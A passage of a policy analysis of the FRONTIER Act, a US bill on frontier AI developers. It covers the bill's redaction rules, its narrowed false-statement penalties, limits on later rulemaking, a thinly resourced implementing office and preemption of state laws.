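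The bill's redaction rules weaken its duty to publish. A developer may black out parts of its reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". This last category could cover almost anything a reader would want to know about how the company prevents a catastrophe. If officials think a verifier's report is too heavily redacted, they can ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions, but the bill provides no such review for the yearly audit. It also exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, so the public would see only the version the developer had edited.

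The ban on false statements has narrowed too. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general. The FRONTIER Act penalizes them only in three documents: the transparency report for a new model, the ownership and contact statement that large developers file, and the report that the largest developers send the department after a verifier's assessment. For the transparency report, the penalty applies only if the developer knew the statement was inaccurate. General fraud law might still apply to misleading public statements made elsewhere.

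Limits on later rulemaking can do the most lasting damage, because duties written for the models of 2026 may not suit later ones. Anthropic's leaked October draft would have gone furthest, by never letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. The FRONTIER Act instead orders the department to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. However, it lets officials raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, so the duties could come to cover fewer companies but not more.

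Rules also need people to write them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the responsible official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write the framework requirements, the licensing system for verifiers, the conflict-of-interest rules and the tests for when a changed model needs a new report. The bill provides no money for this beyond the fees that pay for the register of developers. The Energy Department, with a far larger staff, missed all 34 of its deadlines for appliance standards.

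If the office wrote weak rules or none, a developer could meet every duty in the act with a vague framework, a friendly auditor and a heavily redacted report. States could do little about it under the FRONTIER Act, because its preemption clause covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Under Trahan's November revision, Illinois could assign auditors at random, and California could limit what a company may redact.
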